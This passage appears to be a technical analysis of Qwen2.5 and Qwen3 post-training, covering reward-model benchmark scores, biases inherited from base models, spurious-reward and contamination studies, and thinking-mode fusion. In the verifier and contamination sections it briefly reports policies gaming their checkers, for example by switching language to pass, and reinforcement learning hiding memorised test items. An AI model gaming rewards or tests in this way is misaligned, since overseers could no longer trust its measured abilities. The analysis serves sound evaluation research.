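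Two methods from autumn 2026 keep the objectives separate in other ways. *ORPG* computes a separate policy update for each reward, and *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* treats safety as the primary objective and helpfulness as secondary. Both need a separate score for each objective. Qwen2.5's reward model merged its six criteria into one number before GRPO compared the answers, so the Qwen team would have needed to build a different reward model to use either method.

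## How accurate the Qwen2.5 reward model is on harm, helpfulness and correctness

GRPO makes an answer more likely when the reward model scores it above the rest of its group, whether or not it is better. The Qwen team tested its reward model, Qwen2.5-RM-72B, on four benchmarks and published the scores alongside those of three competing models.

### How to test a reward model

In a pairwise test, the reward model scores two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and passes if it gives the better answer the higher score. Random guessing would pass half the time.

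Best-of-N scores are normally lower than pairwise scores, because the reward model has to score one good answer above several worse ones and fails if any of them scores higher. A reward model that wins 74% of its pairwise comparisons would score a good answer above three worse ones only about 40% of the time if its errors were independent. In practice it would do somewhat better, because a good answer that is scored too low tends to lose to several others at once.

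The Qwen team used these benchmarks:

- *RewardBench* (2024) was the first general benchmark for reward models. Its 2,985 pairs cover chat, chat with subtly flawed answers ("Chat Hard"), safety and reasoning. The safety pairs include requests that a model should refuse and requests that it shouldn't.
- RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models. It has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 supplied most of the labels, with some checking by people.
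- PPE, which *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced, has 18,593 prompts. Most of its parts pair correct with incorrect answers to questions from existing tests. One part uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models.
- Human-Preference-Chinese is Alibaba's own. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives neither its size nor the source of its labels.

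None of the four has a category for debiasing, the last of the six labelling criteria.

### The scores

Nexusflow, an American company, made the Athene model, and Nvidia made the other two rivals. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Qwen2.5-RM-72B | Athene-RM-70B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: chat | 97.21 | 98.32 | 97.50 | 95.80 |
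| RewardBench: chat hard | 78.73 | 70.61 | 85.70 | 87.10 |
| RewardBench: safety | 92.71 | 92.10 | 95.10 | 91.50 |
| RewardBench: reasoning | 97.65 | 92.19 | 98.10 | 93.60 |
| **RewardBench: average** | 91.59 | 88.32 | 94.10 | 92.00 |
| RMB: helpfulness, pairwise | 78.83 | 80.82 | 75.28 | 68.70 |
| RMB: helpfulness, best-of-N | 65.72 | 67.24 | 61.02 | 48.85 |
| RMB: harmlessness, pairwise | 73.94 | 80.83 | 69.96 | 70.84 |
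| RMB: harmlessness, best-of-N | 56.35 | 67.02 | 52.00 | 50.92 |
| **RMB: average** | 68.71 | 73.98 | 64.57 | 59.83 |
| PPE: human preference | 64.80 | 66.48 | 64.32 | 59.28 |
| PPE: instruction following (IFEval) | 67.97 | 62.15 | 63.40 | 62.66 |
| PPE: graduate-level science (GPQA) | 59.80 | 59.26 | 59.14 | 56.56 |
| PPE: mathematics (MATH) | 81.48 | 79.14 | 69.73 | 65.12 |
| PPE: programming (MBPP-Plus) | 64.34 | 67.97 | 55.62 | 49.15 |
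| PPE: academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 75.66 | 76.95 | 70.20 | 69.69 |
| **PPE: average without human preference** | 69.85 | 69.09 | 63.62 | 60.64 |
| Human-Preference-Chinese | 61.27 | 61.11 | 59.95 | 50.46 |

The Qwen team writes that its model leads on PPE and on the Chinese test, but both leads over Athene are small. On PPE, the Qwen model is ahead only on the average of the five tests with correct answers, and Athene predicts the human votes better. On the Chinese test, whose size is unknown, the Qwen model leads by 0.16 points, which could easily be chance.

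### Harm and helpfulness

Qwen2.5-RM-72B scores 92.71 on RewardBench's safety pairs but 73.94 on RMB's harmlessness pairs. The three other models compared also score at least 11 points lower on RMB, so most of the gap comes from differences between the tests. A likely reason is that many of RewardBench's safety pairs contain a refusal and an answer that complies, so the reward model mainly has to detect whether the prompt calls for a refusal. Choosing the less harmful of two similar answers is harder, and some of the errors counted on RMB may be disagreements with GPT-4.

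Harmlessness looks like a relative weakness of Qwen's reward model, at least by RMB's standard. The model scores 78.83 on helpfulness and 73.94 on harmlessness. The two parts use different prompts and one may be harder, so it is more useful to compare Qwen with Athene on each part. Qwen trails Athene by 2.0 points on helpfulness and 6.9 on harmlessness in the pairwise tests, and by 1.5 and 10.7 in the best-of-N tests. On RewardBench's safety pairs, though, Qwen is slightly ahead of Athene.

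An RMB score also seems to depend heavily on general answer quality. In the WorldPM project, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model only on votes from the mathematics board of StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. The model can't have learned much about weapons or insults from those votes, but it averaged 75.0% on RMB, compared with 72.3% for ArmoRM, an open general-purpose reward model.

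There is also no single correct standard of harm to measure against. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) points out that what counts as safe depends on local law, culture and the product's purpose, whereas an ordinary reward model learns one fixed notion of harmlessness during training. The paper's own model takes a written safety policy as input along with the answer, so a developer can change the standard without retraining the model. The Qwen2.5 reward model's score of 73.94 measures how well the notion of harmlessness it learned from Alibaba's labels matches RMB's.

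### Correctness

The reward model picks the right answer in 97.65% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs, but in only 59.80% to 81.48% of PPE's pairs with checkable answers. PPE's answers come from strong models, whose mistakes are probably harder to spot. On graduate-level science, the reward model does less than ten percentage points better than guessing. On instruction following, it scores higher than all three models it was compared with, but still picks the answer that breaks the instruction in about a third of pairs.

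These results support the team's decision to teach mathematics, programming and instruction following mainly in the offline stage, where programs check the responses. The relatively good score on MATH may come from the underlying language model as much as from the preference data. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the same data from different starting models. Those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant scored higher on mathematics than some built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

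The Qwen team's results don't report truthfulness separately. The science and knowledge tests check whether the reward model recognizes the right answer to an exam question, not whether it notices an invented citation in a biography. RewardBench 2 added a closer test, in which some of the wrong answers come from models instructed to make subtle factual errors. Each prompt has four answers, so guessing scores 25%. A reward model that another company, Skywork, built on Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on factuality, 94.0% on safety and 50.0% on precise instructions. Like the Qwen2.5 reward model, it is much better at safety than at checking instructions.

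### Accuracy and weight

These percentages measure how often the reward model prefers the better answer, not how much weight it gives each quality. If harmlessness adds w to an answer's score, the model will correctly rank two answers that differ only in harm whenever w is above zero. Weights of 0.01 and 10 would therefore both give 100% accuracy on such pairs. But they would train very different policies, because with a weight of 0.01 nearly any advantage in quality would outweigh the harm.

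The reward model's accuracy on a criterion gives some information about how much weight it puts on that criterion, because real pairs of answers also differ in style, and a heavily weighted criterion is less likely to be outweighed by those differences. Measuring how the model trades one criterion against another would require pairs in which the two conflict, such as a correct but dangerous answer and a harmless but wrong one. The Qwen team reports no separate score for such pairs.

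### Tuning to one benchmark

The team drew two warnings from its tests. One is that optimizing a reward model too much for one benchmark may make it worse on others and could also make the assistant trained with it worse. It cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Its scores fit this warning. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward has the best average on RewardBench and the second-worst on RMB, while Athene has the worst on RewardBench and the best on RMB. This isn't proof, because the models differ in size, data and maker, and nobody tracked one model as its developers tuned it. Athene's low RewardBench average also comes mostly from one category, Chat Hard, so the models may just have different strengths.

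Malik and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence. They built RewardBench 2 largely from unpublished prompts by real users and checked that none appeared in twenty common evaluations. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Part of that drop must come from the format, because RewardBench 2 offers four answers instead of two, which halves the chance of guessing right. More tellingly, scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones Malik and colleagues had trained themselves. They see this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark. But other developers' models may also be more varied, which would weaken the agreement even without tuning.

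### From a better score to a better policy

The team also warns that a higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy. It says it learned this "through iterative experimentation" but doesn't publish the experiments. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had already reported that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with poorer results after reinforcement learning.

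Malik and colleagues tested the link in two ways. For best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven tests, which covered mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and chat. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, so here the benchmark was a good guide. (None of the seven tests measures harm.)

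They then used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Reward models that suited the policy raised its average to roughly 60, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they had started from a different language model than the policy. Training a reward model on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning also hurt results.

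Qwen2.5 probably avoided both problems. The team used the same prompts for the reward model and the policy, and the name Qwen2.5-RM-72B suggests the two also shared a base model. If the result carries over from PPO to GRPO, a few more points on RewardBench would have made little difference.

A good reward model should also give similar scores to equally good answers. RewardBench 2 tests this with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where red and green are both correct. An arbitrary preference for red would add the kind of noise that GRPO magnifies.

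In the Qwen team's WorldPM project, Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's private preference data. One of them had first been trained on 15 million pairs of forum answers. They then used each reward model to train QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, with GRPO. The reward model with forum training produced the better policy on all eight reported tests. On Alibaba's internal tests, programming rose from 56.6 to 64.5 and creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1. So improving the reward model can improve the policy. But the researchers don't give benchmark scores for these two reward models, so readers can't check whether a benchmark would have predicted the result. They also don't report any safety tests of the two policies.

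A policy's measured quality also depends on the test. When WorldPM reward models chose among 256 answers, results on AlpacaEval peaked when the models had trained on only 0.6 million forum pairs, while results on Arena-Hard, another chat test, kept improving up to about 10 million. The judge is instructed to value concise answers in Arena-Hard but not in AlpacaEval, where scores closely followed answer length when they weren't corrected for it.

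### When the policy moves away

Benchmarks test a reward model on fixed pairs of answers, but the policy's answers change during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why this change makes the reward model less accurate, even with unlimited training data. A reward model of limited size can't match human preferences on every possible answer, so training fits it to the kinds of answers in its data. If those answers came from the model after supervised fine-tuning, the fit gets worse as the policy's answers become less like them. The reward then keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

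Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old pairs, but to give each pair the weight

[π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x)] / [π_SFT(y⁺ | x) · π_SFT(y⁻ | x)]

where π is the current policy and π_SFT the model that wrote the answers. Pairs that the current policy might still write count more, and nobody has to label new ones. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, summaries beat the reference summaries 89.6% of the time after three rounds of this method, compared with 80.5% for ordinary PPO. On a chatbot task, the gain was smaller, from 66.1% to 69.5%. Another reward model stood in for human judges, and each Qwen result comes from a single run.

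Most of the improvement may not come from the weighting. Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001, so even a pair a million times more likely under the current policy counts at most 1.4% more. They also made the latest policy the reference model in the penalty for drifting. In a test with another small model, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

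That danger is still real, but the Qwen team had a partial defence against it. The team trained its reward model on answers from several stages of training, including reinforcement learning, so some of them probably resembled what the policy wrote later. The team doesn't publish the reward model's accuracy on answers from the finished policy, which would be more useful than any of the benchmark results.

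### What more preference data improves

The WorldPM results also suggest that reward models' accuracy on harmlessness doesn't improve with scale as their accuracy on correctness does. As Wang and colleagues added forum pairs, reward models of all sizes got better at detecting planted flaws, such as factual errors or polished answers that miss the point, but their agreement with subjective judgements soon stopped improving or got worse. The researchers suspect that raters' tastes conflict, for example over length, and that larger reward models rely less on style than some raters do.

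They also gave a 72-billion-parameter model the forum training first and then fine-tuned it on HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback or RLHFlow. The table compares the results with those of the versions that skipped the forum training:

| Fine-tuning data | Correct mathematics (PPE), without → with | Less harmful answer (RMB), without → with |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 69.9% → 77.2% | 69.4% → 70.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 72.8% → 78.2% | 69.6% → 68.4% |
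| RLHFlow | 79.4% → 83.0% | 60.5% → 60.0% |

The forum pairs helped with mathematics every time and made almost no difference to harmlessness. This isn't very surprising, because StackExchange users seldom vote on whether a harmful request should be answered. A developer therefore can't count on more data alone to improve judgement about harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that subjective areas need better labelling methods more than larger datasets.

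### Values from the base model

A reward model also inherits preferences from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Meta's Llama consistently gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

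To rule out differences in the preference data as the cause of the gap, Christian and colleagues trained small Llama and Gemma reward models on the same pairs. The gap narrowed early in training and then persisted, and offsetting most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen leaned towards relationships even more than those built on Gemma, and training on 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with either the Llama or the Gemma models.

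Qwen2.5's reward model may well share this leaning, though one-word answers reveal little about how it would judge an essay, and a preference for "love" over "freedom" isn't the kind of bias the debiasing criterion names. More generally, sharing a base model with the policy helped in Malik and colleagues' experiments, but it also makes the reward model less likely to correct the policy's leanings. *One Bias After Another* (2026) adds that a reward model may overrate phrasing typical of its own base model, whatever the quality of the answer. GRPO would then reinforce the answer in a group that sounded most like the base model.

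Political bias is closer to the Qwen team's criterion. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested several open reward models, none built on Qwen, and found that all of them scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The larger models leaned further left. The researchers also trained reward models only to prefer true statements, and these usually leaned left too, even with openly political content removed from the training data. Labelling for truthfulness therefore doesn't guarantee political neutrality, and may work against it. It is unknown whether Qwen2.5's reward model also leans left, or whether it leans some other way on Chinese politics.

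General benchmarks are unlikely to reveal such biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) put varying amounts of gender bias into reward models, used them to select job recommendations, and fine-tuned Qwen and two other models on the selection. More bias did not consistently lower the fine-tuned models' MMLU scores and had little effect on instruction following. Finding the bias takes a test designed for it, such as job applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* includes no such test of the reward model.

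## Qwen3: from reasoning training to thinking-mode fusion

The Qwen2.5 team used a reward model for open-ended requests. The first two of Qwen3's four post-training stages leave out such requests and teach the model to write a long chain of thought, meaning step-by-step reasoning in ordinary text. Answers in these stages are judged mainly by whether the final result is right.

### The cold start

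Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does at least occasionally, so it can't strengthen long reasoning in a model that never produces it. The Qwen3 team therefore first fine-tuned the base model on examples of long reasoning, a stage it calls the cold start.

The team collected problems in mathematics, programming, logic and science, each with a verified answer or a set of test cases. It then used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to find and remove two kinds of prompts:

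- Prompts whose answers are hard to verify, including questions with several parts and requests for general writing.
- Problems that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could solve without a chain of thought. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, this keeps the new model from relying on "superficial guessing".

The first rule also removes nearly every prompt where harmlessness or bias would matter. For example, a question about how to talk to your brother about his drinking has no reference answer, so the rule excludes it from the dataset.

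After setting some prompts aside for validation, the team had another of its models, QwQ-32B, write several candidate answers to each of the others. Where QwQ-32B failed every time, human annotators assessed the accuracy of its answers. Where it succeeded at least once, the team rejected any answer that

1. reached a wrong final result,
2. repeated itself substantially,
3. clearly guessed without adequate reasoning,
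4. contained reasoning that didn't match the summary after it,
5. mixed languages or changed style inappropriately, or
6. looked too similar to a possible validation item.

None of these rules mentions harm or bias, but the third and fourth go a little beyond correctness. A response with the right answer still fails if the model merely guessed it, or if the reasoning reaches 48 but the summary gives 52. This is a modest standard of honesty, because a user who reads only the summary should get the result that the reasoning supports. The team doesn't explain how it detected guesses or mismatches.

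In March 2025, Alibaba (2025) announced QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen's *QwQ-32B* (2025) describes its training only briefly. The training also began with a cold start, followed by two steps of reinforcement learning. The first step covered only mathematics and programming, and used an answer checker and a server that ran code against test cases instead of a reward model. The second, shorter step added a general reward model and some rule-based checks. It improved instruction following, agreement with human preferences and tool use, without a significant loss in mathematics or programming. Qwen doesn't name the reward model's criteria. This reward model may have influenced Qwen3 through QwQ-32B's answers, but probably had little influence through its solutions to mathematics problems.

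The team trained on only a selected part of the filtered answers and tried to use few examples and training steps. It wanted to teach basic reasoning patterns and leave room for reinforcement learning to improve on them. A model that copied QwQ-32B too closely would probably write much the same solution every time, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of identical answers.

### Reasoning RL

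The second stage used just 3,995 prompts, compared with about 150,000 preference pairs in Qwen2.5's offline stage. Each prompt had a verifier, a program or procedure that checks the answer. The prompts had to be unused in the cold start, learnable for the model after the cold start, as hard as possible, and spread across many subfields.

The second and third conditions are in tension. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one, while a group of 256 has a 23% chance. This may be why the team found it helpful to sample many answers per prompt, though it doesn't publish how many.

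Off-policy training, in which the policy learns from answers generated by a somewhat older version of itself, also helped. It saves computation because each batch of answers can be used for several updates. It also lets GRPO's clipping take effect, which probably didn't happen in Qwen2.5's online stage.

To keep training stable, the team controlled the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

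H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of a token and the sum runs over all of them. If two tokens have a 50% chance each, H is 0.69. If one has 90% and the other 10%, H is 0.33. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy as the policy settles on whatever has worked so far, and it then stops trying alternatives. The team kept entropy steady or let it rise slowly, but doesn't explain how.

The flagship's score on AIME'24 rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps. AIME has 30 questions a year, so the gain is about four and a half more correct answers. The team reports that the reward and validation scores improved throughout a single run, without anyone adjusting the settings by hand.

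A policy rewarded for correct answers can also learn to write them in the format its checker accepts, because checkers reject some correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. On mathematics, rule-based checkers hardly ever accepted a wrong answer, but they recognized only 86% to 93% of the correct ones, and on general science only 35% to 58%. They often fail when a correct answer has an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. In one experiment, a policy even switched to Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. The Qwen3 team doesn't describe its checkers in enough detail to tell how much of this happened in its own training.

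### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In June 2025, a month after the Qwen3 report, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) questioned what a rise in mathematics scores proves in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the previous generation, with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with progressively worse ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

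| Reward | An answer earned a point if it … | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | matched the true result | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | matched the most common of 64 earlier results | 27.1 |
| Wrong | matched a wrong result that the model had often given | 24.1 |
| Random | won a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | put any result in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards decided by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though they contained no information about mathematics. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse under random or wrong rewards.

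Shao and colleagues first left the mechanism open. In a revised version of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the random gains to clipping. With random rewards, pushes that make a token more likely and pushes that make it less likely should cancel out. Clipping upsets this balance for tokens that are already likely. Take a token with a probability of 0.85 and ε = 0.2:

- Clipping takes effect once the probability falls below 0.68 or rises above 1.02.
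- A probability can't exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies.
- Below the lower limit, clipping cancels further pushes downwards but leaves pushes upwards in place.
- On average, the token therefore becomes more likely.

For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Both limits apply, and their effects roughly balance. Training with random rewards thus strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

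One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was to reason in Python code, which it could not run. Shao and colleagues found that the share of answers with code grew from 65% to over 90% during training. At the start, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. The switch to code can't explain all of the gain from random rewards, though. If both accuracies had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the score only from 49.4% to 60.9%, about half of that gain.

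### Memorized test problems

A rival explanation is contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, too new for either model to have seen, neither completed any of the problems.

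Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic problems, whose solutions could not have been online. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced little improvement. When they rewarded wrong answers and penalized right ones, performance collapsed. They concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from memorization.

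The evidence for memorization is strong, but this second experiment is less decisive because long calculations differ from competition problems in more than novelty. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with ten steps of arithmetic. The rewards also differed. Wu and colleagues rewarded answers for being close to the right number, since exact matches were too rare, whereas the MATH-500 experiments used a right-or-wrong reward.

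Their paper contains a more mundane explanation for much of the gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with Alibaba's official chat template, the fixed markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply, but 72.2% without it. Random rewards added 21.4 points and brought the model to 70.8%, so it may largely have learned to cope with an unfamiliar format and recovered a skill it already had. Correct rewards brought it to 78.5%, above its score without the template.

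*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that random rewards can help even without contamination. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the paper argues that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, that gains also occur in some models outside the Qwen family, and that the strength of the starting model matters most. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also emphasizes what the starting model can already do. It reports training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on "questions" that were strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem, and a Qwen2.5 model and a Llama model showed the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

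### How much of this applies to Qwen3

Qwen3's base models show similar signs of contamination. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem, and the table shows the share of problems that each model completed word for word.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.8% | 16.7% | 0% |
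| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B after post-training | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |

The 14-billion-parameter base model recalled the wording of 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions and of none from 2025. The post-trained version recalled far less, but that doesn't show it was free of contamination. Post-training teaches a model to answer a user instead of continuing the user's text, so it may only be worse at this test. Reinforcement learning can also hide contamination from other tests. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was deliberately fine-tuned on benchmark problems. At first, one detection method ranked a problem the model had seen above an unseen one 91% of the time. After 280 steps of reinforcement learning, it did little better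 than chance.

None of these studies tested the flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B, but *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tested a smaller mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Given only the first 60% of each question, that model scored 23.3% on AIME 2024 and 0% on AIME 2025. All the Qwen3 models were trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, and among the three base models in the table, the larger ones memorized more. So the flagship was very probably trained on AIME 2024 questions too.

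However, memorization can't account for most of the model's ability. The finished flagship scored 85.7 on AIME'24 and 81.5 on AIME'25, for which the smaller models showed almost no sign of recall. The gap is little more than one question, and the two exams may not have been equally hard. The rise from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps remains doubtful, because the team reports it only for AIME'24, the contaminated year. A curve for AIME'25 over the same steps would show how much of the gain was new skill.

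The random-reward findings probably apply less to Qwen3's second stage. Shao and colleagues saw the largest effects in models with no previous reinforcement learning, while nearly every reward produced only minimal gains in models that had already been through it. By the end of the cold start, the Qwen3 flagship had been trained on answers from a model that had undergone extensive reinforcement learning. This training had also covered the format, which removes one easy source of improvement. However, the Qwen team reports no comparison run with random rewards.

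Experiments on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, are inconclusive. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, rewarded wrong answers during training and then looked for traces of memory inside the networks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave higher probability to the answers to contaminated problems after this training, but got worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Copying activity from the trained network into the original, layer by layer, produced a peak at layers 18 to 20, which suggests that recall begins there. Qwen3-8B also improved substantially under wrong rewards. It recalled truncated problems, but training added less to this recall than in the older model, and copying activity produced no similar peak. Two other probes did find patterns like those in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. So Qwen3 doesn't seem immune, though memory may play a smaller part in it.

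Rewards don't fully determine what reinforcement learning strengthens, so a list of Qwen3's rewards may not show every effect of training on its values. If clipping or some other quirk of training amplifies the model's common habits, it could also amplify a tone or political leaning that no verifier scored. Nobody has tested this on Qwen3, and such habits have little chance to appear in answers to mathematics problems.

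### Thinking-mode fusion

After the second stage, the model reasoned at length before every answer, which is slow and expensive for a request such as "Translate 'good morning' into Thai". Alibaba then used more supervised fine-tuning to combine a thinking and a non-thinking mode in one model, instead of offering a second model for quick answers.

For the thinking half of the data, Alibaba reused the cold-start prompts, had the model from the second stage answer them, and kept only answers that passed its checks. This was meant to preserve the gains from reinforcement learning. Training a model on its own successful answers changes it relatively little, whereas training it on QwQ-32B's older answers might have reversed some of those gains.

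The non-thinking data covered programming, mathematics, instruction following, multilingual tasks, creative writing, question answering and role-play, with extra translation tasks to help with languages for which little text exists. This is the first stage of Qwen3's post-training for which the team describes open-ended requests. The team doesn't list safety among the subjects, as the Qwen2 team did for its demonstrations, but the list only gives examples, so the data may still have contained refusals. The team doesn't say how much thinking or non-thinking data it used, or who wrote the non-thinking answers.

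The team used automatically generated checklists to assess the quality of those answers. It publishes no examples, but a checklist for translating a rental contract might include whether all the amounts and dates are there, whether any clause is missing and whether the tone is formal. Checklists are well suited to judging values, because they can include questions specific to each prompt. For a question about painkillers, one item could be whether the answer gives the maximum daily dose. But a biased answer could pass a checklist about completeness and tone, and the team doesn't say what its checklists covered or whether an answer had to satisfy every item.

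Users choose a mode by adding a flag, /think or /no_think, to their message or to the system message, which contains a developer's general instructions. The training examples had this structure:

| Part of the example | Thinking mode | Non-thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| End of the user's message | /think, or no flag | /no_think |
| Thinking block at the start of the reply | Opening marker, written reasoning, closing marker | Opening marker, nothing, closing marker |
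| Rest of the reply | The answer | The answer |

Thinking is the default, so some of the thinking examples had no flag. In longer conversations, the team inserted several flags at random, and each reply used the mode set by the most recent one.

The empty block gives every reply the same format. It also gives developers a stronger way to prevent thinking than the flag, which is part of the user's text and works only because the model has learned to comply with it. A developer can write the empty block into the start of the reply. The thinking section is then already closed, so the natural continuation is an answer.

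### The thinking budget

A useful side effect of fusion is that users can limit the length of the reasoning. When the model reaches the limit, the software stops the reasoning and inserts a sentence beginning "Considering the limited time by the user" to announce that the solution must now follow directly. It then adds the closing marker, and the model answers from the reasoning it has done so far.

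According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team never explicitly trained the model to answer after partial reasoning. The team attributes this ability to the model having learned to answer both after complete reasoning and after none. This is plausible, but the team's account of the stage includes no test of whether the model could already do it before fusion. A model from the second stage had seen many examples of an answer following a closing marker, and the inserted sentence itself makes an answer the likely next step.

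The two modes can behave differently even though they share a network. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a method that trains a model to imitate the predictions it makes when shown a reference solution. For Qwen3 models, they found that the reference solution contributed little to the improvement in mathematics, and that much more came from having the non-thinking mode imitate the thinking mode. They tested small models that had learned both modes by distillation, but the result shows that skills in one mode don't automatically carry over to the other. The same could be true of standards for handling harmful or political requests, so a safety test in one mode is weak evidence about the other.

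### Separate models, and a return to one

In July 2025, less than three months after Qwen3's release, the Qwen team announced that it would stop using the hybrid design and train separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" models. It said it had consulted its users and wanted the best possible quality. This suggests that fusion lowered quality, but the new models don't show by how much, because the team had also changed other parts of the training, including switching from GRPO to GSPO. The Instruct versions included smaller models such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. *Seirênes* (2026) dates that model's public release to August.

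The open-weight Qwen3.5 models, which Alibaba began releasing in February 2026, again offer thinking and non-thinking modes in one network. The flagship thinks by default, but developers can turn thinking off.

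## Qwen3: the rewards of the final stage, and distillation into small models

The last stage for the largest Qwen3 models, General RL, extends reinforcement learning to everyday requests. Until then, the team had used it only on problems with checkable answers. The stage covers more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* sorts the tasks into five groups but lists neither the individual tasks nor their criteria.

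| Group | What earns a reward | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Meeting the user's demands on content, format, length and structured output | "Suggest exactly three packed lunches, none with nuts" |
| Format following | Keeping to conventions, such as obeying the mode flags and marking where the reasoning ends | The user turns thinking off, and the model answers at once |
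| Preference alignment | Helpfulness, engagement and style in open-ended answers | "I've just moved to a new city and know nobody. What should I do?" |
| Agent ability | Calling tools correctly over several turns, with feedback from a real environment | The model finds that a train is full and looks up the next one |
| Specialized scenarios | Criteria made for one setting, such as accuracy when answering from retrieved documents | "Does my warranty cover the battery?" |

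Moral and political questions would most naturally belong in the preference alignment group, because they are open-ended. The team defines preference alignment as "helpfulness, engagement, and style" and wants it to give users a more natural and satisfying experience. Engagement and style describe how an answer comes across, so a warm, lively answer about moving to a new city could do well on both even if it were slightly wrong.

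### Three ways to score an answer

The first type of reward is a rule. If a user asks for five vegetarian dishes in a numbered list, a program can count the numbered lines and give one point if there are five, even if some of the dishes contain meat.

The second type of reward is a grade from a language model that is given a reference answer. Suppose the question is when the Berlin Wall fell, the reference is "9 November 1989", and the response is that the border opened on a Thursday evening in 1989, the ninth of November. A rule that looks for the exact string would reject this response, but the team's judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, can match the two dates.

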